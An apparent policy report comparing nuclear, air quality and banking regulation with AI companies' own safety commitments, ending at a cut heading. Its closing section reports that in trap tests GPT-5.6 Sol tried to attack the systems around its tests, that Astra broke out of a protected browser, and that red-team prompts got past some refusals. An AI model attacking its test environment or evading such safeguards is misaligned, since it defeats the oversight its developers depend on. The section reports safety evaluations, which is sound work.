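Congress began the latest round of changes with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the safe use of nuclear energy. The NRC's old mission was to license and regulate nuclear materials to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Its new mission, adopted in January 2025, is to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment"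 of nuclear technology. This makes deployment part of how the NRC defines its safety work, though it is not quite a duty to promote the industry.

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against the most remote risks, and ordered a "wholesale revision" of its rules. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, proposals were due within nine months and final rules within 18, which made the last deadline 23 November 2026. Trump also ordered fixed licensing deadlines enforced by fee caps, staff cuts outside reactor licensing, and a review of radiation standards.

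Three weeks later the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, and he called the dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted lighter rules, resigned that summer. She cited family reasons, but two people told Camacho that she was either protesting or expecting Trump to fire her.

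The White House now also reviews the NRC's draft rules. An order from February 2025 requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, before publishing them. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the NRC and the office cannot agree. The public sees a draft only after they have agreed, so it cannot tell what the White House changed.

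The review has delayed rules that the industry wanted. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports new reactors, counted 211 days for a draft rule on fusion machines and 140 days for a final rule exempting some projects from environmental review.

The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional role, has also gained influence. One of its legal advisers, Seth Cohen, sits on a steering committee with the NRC's top staff. Under Trump's orders, the Energy and Defense Departments can authorise test reactors for their own purposes, and the NRC must offer a faster route to a commercial licence for designs those departments have tested. In September 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Cohen had expected the NRC to "rubber-stamp" the departments' work. Wright said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen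 had only suggested the agencies carry out their safety reviews at the same time.

The NRC completed the faster route in October 2026 with a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from the two departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would bypass civilian oversight, partly because some military data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, thinks the real test will be how the agency treats the first designs the departments have already approved.

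In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation into three main lines of work: new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026) reports that each would combine licensing with inspection under a single point of accountability, and that the agency hoped to finish by the end of September. This is a milder step than the offshore merger, because licensing and inspection are both safety work. But Three Mile Island investigators found that licensing had crowded out safety, and inspectors may now report to managers with licensing deadlines.

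### The rules completed by the deadline

Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials said in March 2026 they were on target for the November deadline. In May the NRC (2026) counted 27 planned sets of rules, of which it had finished five and proposed seven more. The agency normally works on three to six a year. An NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) said the agency would do in about two years what usually takes five to seven. By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027, according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

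The rules that the NRC finished under the order by 23 November 2026 were largely about procedure:

- In November 2025 it deleted some of its rules of practice as duplicative or inconsistent with statute, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).
- It put expiry dates on some rules under Trump's separate 2025 order on the subject.
- It changed its licensing fees from August 2026, as a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) shows.
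- In October 2026 it let applicants reuse the Energy and Defense Departments' reactor data.
- On 3 November it set deadlines for hearings in which someone contests a licence. It dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- On 17 November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

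A new licensing system for advanced reactors also became final in March 2026, but Congress had asked for it in a law that took effect in 2019. The NRC's largest proposal, on reactor licensing and siting, appeared in the summer of 2026, at least four months after the order's deadline for proposals.

The advisory committee is the one that objected to Fermi 1, and Congress wrote it into law in 1957. Under the new rule it will no longer review applications to renew licences or report every three years on the NRC's safety research. It also loses the right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC says it has kept the reviews that the statute requires. The powers it is removing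 rested only on the agency's own rules. The House has passed a bill that would also change the committee's role in law.

The proposal that would affect safety most directly is about radiation. For about 50 years, plants and hospitals have had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. The NRC now wants to drop this principle and require stricter precautions only as doses approach the limits, which would stay the same. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes Nieh as saying that the agency is "just removing the ambiguity".

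The "as low as reasonably achievable" principle depends on the assumption that any radiation dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Experts disagree about whether this holds at very low doses, and critics argue that reducing those doses further costs more than the harm it prevents. In 2021 the NRC denied petitions to abandon the assumption. The Energy Department dropped the principle in January 2026, citing in its memo the aim of advancing its discussions with the NRC. The new proposal may be scientifically sound, but the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, changed its position first and wanted the NRC to follow.

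### The case for reform

Licences for new plants have usually taken several years, and applicants pay for NRC staff's time by the hour. The ADVANCE Act's reduced rate for advanced reactors was $148 an hour in 2025, less than half the normal rate. The advisory committee has had to review every application for a new reactor, even for familiar designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance interviewed regulators, NRC staff and committee members, and concluded that the reviews of new designs were valuable but those of familiar designs were too long and generally not useful.

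Trump's order also argues that the NRC ignores the risks of other energy sources. This is a serious point, because a regulator that counts only reactor accidents will overlook the harm from a coal plant that runs in a reactor's place.

The agency has recently worked faster. It renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its quickest renewal ever, and issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, says this has not lowered safety standards and that efficiency can improve safety by focusing reviewers on the most important issues.

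It is less clear that licensing is what has held the industry back. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, and the NRC had increased its staff by about a third to handle the applications. Construction began on only four new reactors in that period. Longstreth and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the recession, cheap shale gas and the weakness of an industry that had not built reactors for years, though they also mention regulatory costs. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the current overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation was the obstacle.

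Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing too, but through a few targeted changes. They argue that constant restructuring can slow an agency down while staff and companies learn the new system, and that investors need the public to trust the regulator for decades.

### Has the NRC lost its independence?

Three current officials told Camacho the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this, saying the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but still makes its own regulatory decisions.

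The officials spoke anonymously, so their account is hard to check. The commission has the same formal powers as before, and none of its critics has pointed to a licence it granted under pressure for an unsafe reactor. The White House review is firmer evidence, because the NRC itself confirmed that the president settles disagreements. That gives the president a say over a safety rule's contents before the public can comment on them.

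Outsiders also have less information about the NRC's decisions than they used to. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, told senators in May 2026 that the NRC no longer published all its commissioners' votes on certain matters. He thinks the agency is doing good work but wants to be able to verify it.

Staff losses could weaken oversight even if nobody interferes. The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Bradley Crowell, a Democratic commissioner, told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The order's deadlines also give the remaining staff more work.

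### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

When the White House dismissed Hanson, the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* still allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent commissions from dismissal. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

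The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The 1935 judges had treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The majority instead concluded that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

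The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the NRC, like the FTC, writes binding rules and decides contested cases, and its commissioners had the same protection from removal in nearly the same words. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects further litigation over which agencies the ruling covers.

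On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of making false statements on mortgage documents. The Court held that she was entitled to at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also upheld the governors' legal protection against dismissal, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of two early national banks that were independent of the president.

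The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The majority's answer depends on history, so it does not help a safety regulator, however strong the practical case for protecting one. The Fed's governors also write bank rules, but they keep their protection because of their role in setting interest rates.

The majority also doubted that such protection produces neutral experts, since commissioners free of the president may become more dependent on Congress. The NRC's experience with Senator Domenici gives this some support. But the 100 senators disagree with one another, while the president alone can now replace a commissioner as soon as a decision displeases him. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will swing more between administrations. Safety rules could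 then loosen after an election, even without the fading memory that drives the regulatory cycle.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can no longer rely on removal protection for most regulators, but it still controls how agencies are structured and how they act. The Congressional Research Service describes most of the options below. The last column gives the main weakness of each.

| Tool | How it limits the president | Weakness |
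|---|---|---|
| A separate agency created by statute | He cannot merge it with the industry's promoter by order | He can direct both agencies |
| Senate confirmation | He needs the Senate's consent for new leaders | The Senate may share his views |
| A quorum (a minimum number of members present) | If he dismisses too many, the agency cannot act | The agency cannot tighten rules either |
| A supermajority vote | If the law also limits each party's seats, some members of the other party must agree | Decisions are slower, and may stall |
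| Required procedures, such as public comment or expert review | He cannot lawfully skip them | An agency may do only the legal minimum |
| Taking powers back from the agency | Congress makes the decision itself | The president can veto the law |

If Congress required four of the NRC's five commissioners to approve any change to a safety rule, at least one commissioner from outside the president's party would have to agree, because no party may hold more than three seats. The president could dismiss the commissioners from outside that party, but then the NRC could not change the rules until the Senate confirmed replacements. Keeping the existing rules is the safer default for a hazard that causes rare disasters. The requirement should probably not apply to emergency orders, since the NRC may need to shut down a reactor at once.

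Congress has so far shown more interest in faster licensing than in the regulator's independence. In November 2026 the House passed a bill to end mandatory hearings on some licences when nobody affected asks for one (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). It also passed a bill to make the Energy Department disclose more about the nuclear facilities it authorises. The second bill would restore some public scrutiny but would not make the NRC more independent.

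### Japan after Fukushima

Japan separated nuclear promotion from safety regulation much later than the United States did. Until 2012 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company.

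In September 2012 Japan's government replaced its old agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and can dismiss them only on grounds set out in law. The law also barred its staff, in principle, from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The new regulator has used its independence. Since 2013, every Japanese reactor has had to meet stricter standards before restarting, and by the end of 2024 only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted. In November 2024 the regulator formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new standards.

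But the regulator has lost control of one important limit. After the accident, parliament amended the law that the safety regulator applies to limit reactors to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20 years. In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, parliament moved the limit to an electricity law that the industry ministry applies. Operators can now exclude some of the time a reactor spent shut down, so it may run more than 60 years after it first started.

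The regulator's members had accepted their part of the change by four votes to one. The majority considered a reactor's lifespan a matter of energy policy, while the dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did not make reactors safer. This change needed a new law, unlike most of the recent American ones, and the dissenting vote was public. In place of the fixed limit, the regulator must now approve a plan for managing each reactor's ageing after 30 years of operation and at least every ten years after that.

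## Mandatory reviews of air quality standards and bank rules

Two US laws require agencies to re-examine whole sets of rules at fixed intervals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its air quality limits every five years, and since 1997 it has tightened its main limit on fine particles twice. Banking agencies must review their rules every ten years to find ones to cut. Both laws require reviews without setting expiry dates, so the rules cannot lapse as the chemical security programme did.

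### How EPA reviews an air quality limit

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national limits on six common pollutants, including particulate matter, ozone and lead. EPA could already revise a limit at any time, but in 1977 Congress required it to review the limits every five years. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit describes this duty as an "action-forcing device" that keeps the limits from falling too far behind the science.

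The EPA Administrator must set each limit at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this wording bars EPA from considering cost when it sets the limit. States can consider cost when they decide how to meet it. The Court also read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary, so EPA does not have to aim for zero pollution.

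The review of particulate matter that ended in 2020 went through these steps:

1. EPA's scientists assessed the research on how particles affect health and published their assessment in 2019.
2. Other staff worked out which limits that evidence could support.
3. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outside experts whom the Administrator appoints, gave its advice. The law times this advice to arrive about a year before EPA's deadline.
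4. The Administrator proposed a decision and invited public comments. He must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.
5. He announced the final decision in December 2020.
6. Opponents challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which has sole jurisdiction over national air quality limits.

If EPA misses a deadline, anyone can give it 60 days' notice and then sue. A judge can order EPA to decide by a certain date but cannot choose the limit.

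### The annual limit for fine particles

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, much thinner than a human hair. They come from fires, engines, farms and industry, and researchers have linked them to heart attacks and asthma. The EPA regulates them mainly by limiting their average concentration over a year, in micrograms per cubic metre. It averages three years of data, so a place with annual averages of 8.0, 9.5 and 9.8 would have a result of 9.1, which meets the old limit of 12 but exceeds the present limit of 9.

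| Decision | Annual limit | Years since the previous decision | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 (first limit) | 10 | Mandatory review, under a court order |
| 2006 | 15 (unchanged) | 9 | Mandatory review, under a court-approved settlement |
| 2012 | 12 | 6 | Mandatory review, under a court-approved deadline |
| 2020 | 12 (unchanged) | 8 | Mandatory review |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 | Optional early revision |

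EPA took more than five years to finish each of the four mandatory reviews in the table, and it finished three of them only after outsiders sued. Without those lawsuits, the five-year requirement might have become another rule that fell into disuse.

No disaster prompted any of these decisions. Fine particles harm people every day, so researchers can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, and each review gives EPA a chance to act on the findings. Regular reviews would work less well for hazards such as oil well blowouts, which are too rare to produce much new evidence every five years.

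### The decisions of 2020 and 2024

The advisory committee could not agree in 2020. Some members wanted to keep the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter because they thought the link between fine particles and early death was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the average was already below 12. The Administrator sided with the first group, noting that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5, above the limit. This was a weak argument, because the studies of the cleanest places are the best evidence on whether 12 is low enough, and an average across all the main studies obscures their results.

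Health groups and others sued, but President Biden took office a month later and EPA asked the court to put the case on hold. The hold has lasted more than five years, so no court has ruled on whether the 2020 decision was lawful.

EPA reopened the question in June 2021. Its scientists wrote a supplement to the 2019 assessment, focused on newer studies, rather than starting a full review. A largely new committee unanimously agreed that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, the rest recommended one between 10 and 11, and EPA chose 9.

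The five-year duty only partly explains the present limit. EPA kept the limit unchanged in the mandatory review and later chose to lower it under a new president. But the supplement built on the assessment that EPA had to write for the mandatory review, which probably saved a good deal of time.

### The attempt to withdraw the 2024 limit

Industry groups and 25 states challenged EPA's 2024 limit on fine particulate matter in court. EPA defended the limit until President Trump returned to office, then said it would write a replacement. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike the limit down, in a motion that "confesses error", as quoted by Wright, a lawyer in Arkansas. To replace the limit through rulemaking, EPA would have had to publish a proposal, take comments and defend a different limit on health grounds. In *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*,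 Vargas (2026) sees the motion as part of a wider effort by the administration to avoid that process.

The court refused in June 2026. EPA had argued that it could not lawfully revise a limit early without the "thorough review" that the five-year duty requires. The judges held that this requirement applies only to the five-yearly reviews, and that *Whitman* rules out considering cost in a revision too. *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* describes the opinion's author, Judge Douglas Ginsburg, as a libertarian who is unsympathetic to regulation, so politics is an unlikely explanation for the result.

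The ruling could also help an administration that wants looser limits. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the current EPA can now reconsider a limit early without a thorough review. The agency would still have to justify the new limit on health grounds, but the D.C. Circuit gives EPA's reading of scientific data "an extreme degree of deference".

The states have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argue in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that a full review matters more as the limit falls, because each reduction makes the evidence less certain and compliance more expensive. The US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups filed a similar request in August (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

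Some critics say that many places cannot meet the limit. Shapiro and Burrus note in *Amicus Brief* that wildfires produce 44% of fine particles nationwide. States can ask EPA to disregard readings from exceptional fires, but they must document each case. The national average fell from 13.5 to 7.6 over the first two decades of the century, so much of the country was already below the new limit of 9 when EPA adopted it.

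The limit was still in force in mid-November 2026 (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026), but it has had little practical effect so far. States do not have to clean up an area until EPA officially lists it as exceeding the limit. EPA missed its February 2026 deadline for those lists, and two groups of plaintiffs sued in April. In July a federal judge in California ordered EPA to finish the lists by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). Listed areas will then generally have until the end of 2033 to comply, almost ten years after EPA adopted the limit.

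### Who chooses the advisers

Courts give the committee's advice great weight. A lawyer at Foley Hoag once called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". In 2006 the committee recommended a limit of 13 or 14, but EPA kept 15, and three years later the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back for a better explanation. In 2012 and 2024 EPA chose a figure within the range that the committee or most of its members recommended, and the court upheld it both times.

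That gives each administration a strong reason to choose friendly advisers. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) describes three wholesale replacements, in the first Trump administration, under Biden in 2021 and again under Trump. According to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*, two of the seven members appointed in 2021 had served under Trump, so "wholesale" slightly overstates the second replacement.

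In January 2025 the members learned by email that EPA was "resetting" the committee, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. EPA said it wanted to reverse the committee's politicisation under Biden. The seats stayed empty until spring 2026, when Administrator Lee Zeldin appointed seven members to serve until 2028, including two from state air pollution agencies. The chair is Tony Cox, a consultant who also led the committee during the review that ended in 2020. E&E News' *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* reports that two of the new members represent industry and none is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee.

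Seven people cannot cover every relevant science, so EPA used to add a panel of specialists for each pollutant. It disbanded the particle panel in 2018, during the review that kept the limit at 12. In July 2026, former committee members and two advocacy groups called for restoring such panels in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting*.

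### The ten-yearly review of bank rules

The Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1996, by contrast, requires banking agencies to invite comments on their rules at least every ten years and, where appropriate, remove those that are outdated, unnecessary or unduly burdensome. It does not require them to look for rules that are too weak, and it sets up no expert committee. The agencies rely heavily on comments, and banks have more reason to send them than depositors do, as Olson's theory would predict.

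| | Air quality limits | Bank rules |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Five years | Ten years |
| Legal question | Which limit protects public health? | Which rules are outdated or too burdensome? |
| Cost to industry | EPA may not consider it | A main reason for the review |
| Outside advice | A scientific committee | Public comments |
| If the agency does too little | Anyone can sue over a missed deadline | Congress can complain |

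The agencies' joint report to Congress in March 2017 described four main efforts to reduce the burden on banks. The agencies planned to simplify capital rules for small banks, shorten small banks' quarterly financial reports, require fewer professional appraisals for commercial property loans, and let more banks go longer between inspections. Congress had already ordered the change to inspections in 2015.

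The 2018 banking law also covered all four areas and went further in several. For example, it raised the asset limit for banks that qualify for less frequent inspections from $1 billion to $3 billion. So the review may have helped the case for relief for small banks. It probably contributed much less to the law's most important change, the higher size threshold for strict supervision. That change was not among the four efforts. A few months after the agencies reported, a Treasury report ordered by President Trump recommended it.

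GAO's *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026) found that the outcomes of the bank rule review were often hard to identify and that their connection to later rule changes was often unclear. Some of the actions in the 2017 report came from other laws.

The current round began in 2024. ABA Banking Journal reports that the agencies still had no documented procedure for identifying outdated rules or deciding what to do about them. GAO recommended that they write one and assess costs and benefits. That assessment might protect some rules, because the agencies would have to estimate what each rule prevents. The agencies neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations and described what they had already done, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO report reinforces Trump administration's regulatory reform agenda for the banking industry* (2026). Regulators have also proposed much larger cuts to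 capital requirements through ordinary rulemaking, which they could have done without any review.

### What makes a review effective

These two cases suggest that a review's effect depends on the question reviewers must legally answer, who advises them and who can enforce the review. The legal question seems to matter most for whether a review tightens or loosens a rule. Since 1997, EPA has sometimes lowered the annual limit for fine particles and has never raised it. When EPA wanted to drop the 2024 limit, it could not do so just because the limit cost too much, whereas bank regulators can treat cost as a reason to cut a rule.

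Two cases are not much evidence, and the difference between them has another possible explanation. Research kept finding harm at lower concentrations, which would have put pressure on EPA to tighten its limits under almost any law. The health test doesn't guarantee tighter limits either. In 1979 EPA applied it and relaxed the hourly ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million.

The advisers influence the limit, but they are not a separate safeguard while the Administrator can replace them all. The 2020 and 2024 decisions came under the same statute but different committees and presidents, so it is impossible to tell how much the committee contributed. Fixed, staggered terms would make it harder for one administration to choose every member. A bar on dismissing advisers might survive *Trump v. Slaughter* because they give advice rather than exercise executive power, but the ruling did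 not decide that.

Enforcement by outsiders mainly determines whether a review happens. Lawsuits forced EPA to finish late reviews and set a date for listing polluted areas, but they could not make it choose a stricter limit. Nobody has similar power over the bank review, which may be why it is hard to find anything it changed. Weak enforcement may help good rules survive when a law's purpose is to remove rules, but it would be a serious flaw in a law meant to keep protection up to date.

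### The cost of reviewing every five years

The main practical objection to the Clean Air Act's timetable is that it takes up too much of EPA's staff time. EPA must review the standards for six pollutants every five years, so it has to finish more than one review a year on average, each with a scientific assessment, committee meetings and public comments. Its record suggests that it cannot keep up. A court can then determine which pollutant EPA reviews first, whether or not it is the most dangerous. The D.C. Circuit accepted part of this objection in 2026, saying that making EPA use "limited resources" on studies unlikely to affect the outcome could delay a revision without improving it.

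The burden may grow because EPA announced in July 2025 that it would close its Office of Research and Development, whose scientists had written the assessments. A thorough review of the particle limits was due by the end of that year, but E&E News's list of reviews under way in 2026 included only lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides.

In 2017 the House passed a bill to lengthen the interval between air quality reviews from five years to ten, but the Senate never voted on it. A longer interval would save staff time, and EPA could still act early if new evidence appeared, though the only early revision of the annual fine-particle limit followed a change of president. Agencies also often miss such deadlines. EPA has taken between six and ten years to complete reviews due every five, so a ten-year requirement might produce a review every 15 years.

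## AI companies' own if-then commitments

Governments wrote the rules in the six cases so far, but frontier AI companies began by writing their own. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability.

The developer first describes a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems without human help. It then chooses tests for that capability. Finally, it says what it will do if a model has the capability, such as block dangerous requests, protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) against theft, or stop training.

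If-then commitments resemble the automatic triggers for weak banks, but Congress wrote those and regulators enforce them. An AI developer writes its own trigger, runs most of the tests and can change the rule. Capability is also harder to measure than capital. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right prompt or tool. Companies therefore sometimes apply safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has reached the capability threshold.

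If-then commitments might suit quiet periods because they tie safeguards to what a model can do, so the safeguards don't need a recent disaster to justify them. But a company makes the commitment while the capability is still distant and the commitment requires little of it. By the time the company has to add the safeguards, its rivals may be close behind, which would make the commitment harder to keep.

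### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI says company frameworks like this one later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

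Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities outran its safety measures. The news site Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer abide by this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

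Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies more on disclosure. It provides for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. An appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three times in its first two years, then four more times by July 2026. Unlike a US agency, Anthropic does not have to defend such changes in court.

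Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because competition had grown stronger and effective regulation was lacking. The industry had also not come to agree about the risks, as Anthropic had hoped it would. Its main argument, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that a pause by one developer while others continued could produce "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

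The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why others should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Other critics object that the earlier policy read as a promise, and that Anthropic could have written it as an offer that depended on what rivals did if that was what it meant.

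Anthropic's argument is serious because a pause by one of several evenly matched companies might do little to reduce the overall danger. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge that a company drops under competition offers little protection when it is most needed. Bank supervisors apply one another's buffer rates, but Anthropic has no comparable way to bind its rivals, so its argument also supports legislation.

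Competition was enough to make Anthropic drop the pledge, some months before the incidents of summer 2026 drew wide attention to the danger. No disaster had prompted the pledge, so forgetting one cannot be why it weakened.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its own version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and called it a "living document". It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. A 2025 revision kept only the high and critical grades, which probably mattered little because OpenAI was already free to release medium-risk models. Testing for the spread of disinformation, which had been mandatory, also became voluntary, according to Fortune (2025).

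The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model at the High level is released, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for the Critical level. This is a strong trigger on paper, but an internal advisory group only recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

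The revision also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as OpenAI put it. The company set four conditions. It would:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
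- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune reported criticism of this clause. The promise to announce any change makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards unnoticed, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other three conditions. The clause would also let OpenAI keep lowering its safeguards as a careless rival lowered its own, as long as OpenAI's stayed a little stricter. It does not require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards later.

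### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 7 August, while testing a much stronger model, Astra, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, which it had concluded the night before (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

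On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

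The framework then required safeguards against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added monitoring that can stop a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, so preventing misuse also depends heavily on the other safeguards.

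OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and AFP reported that the company had begun releasing the model on 3 September.

The rule made OpenAI protect the model during development as well as before release, but OpenAI decided when the rule applied. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. By then it considered its new protections adequate, so the declaration did not force it to stop anything. The order of events may reflect how long testing takes, but it means nobody has seen OpenAI declare a model Critical while the required safeguards were missing.

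OpenAI's ability to apply the framework also depends on its staff. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

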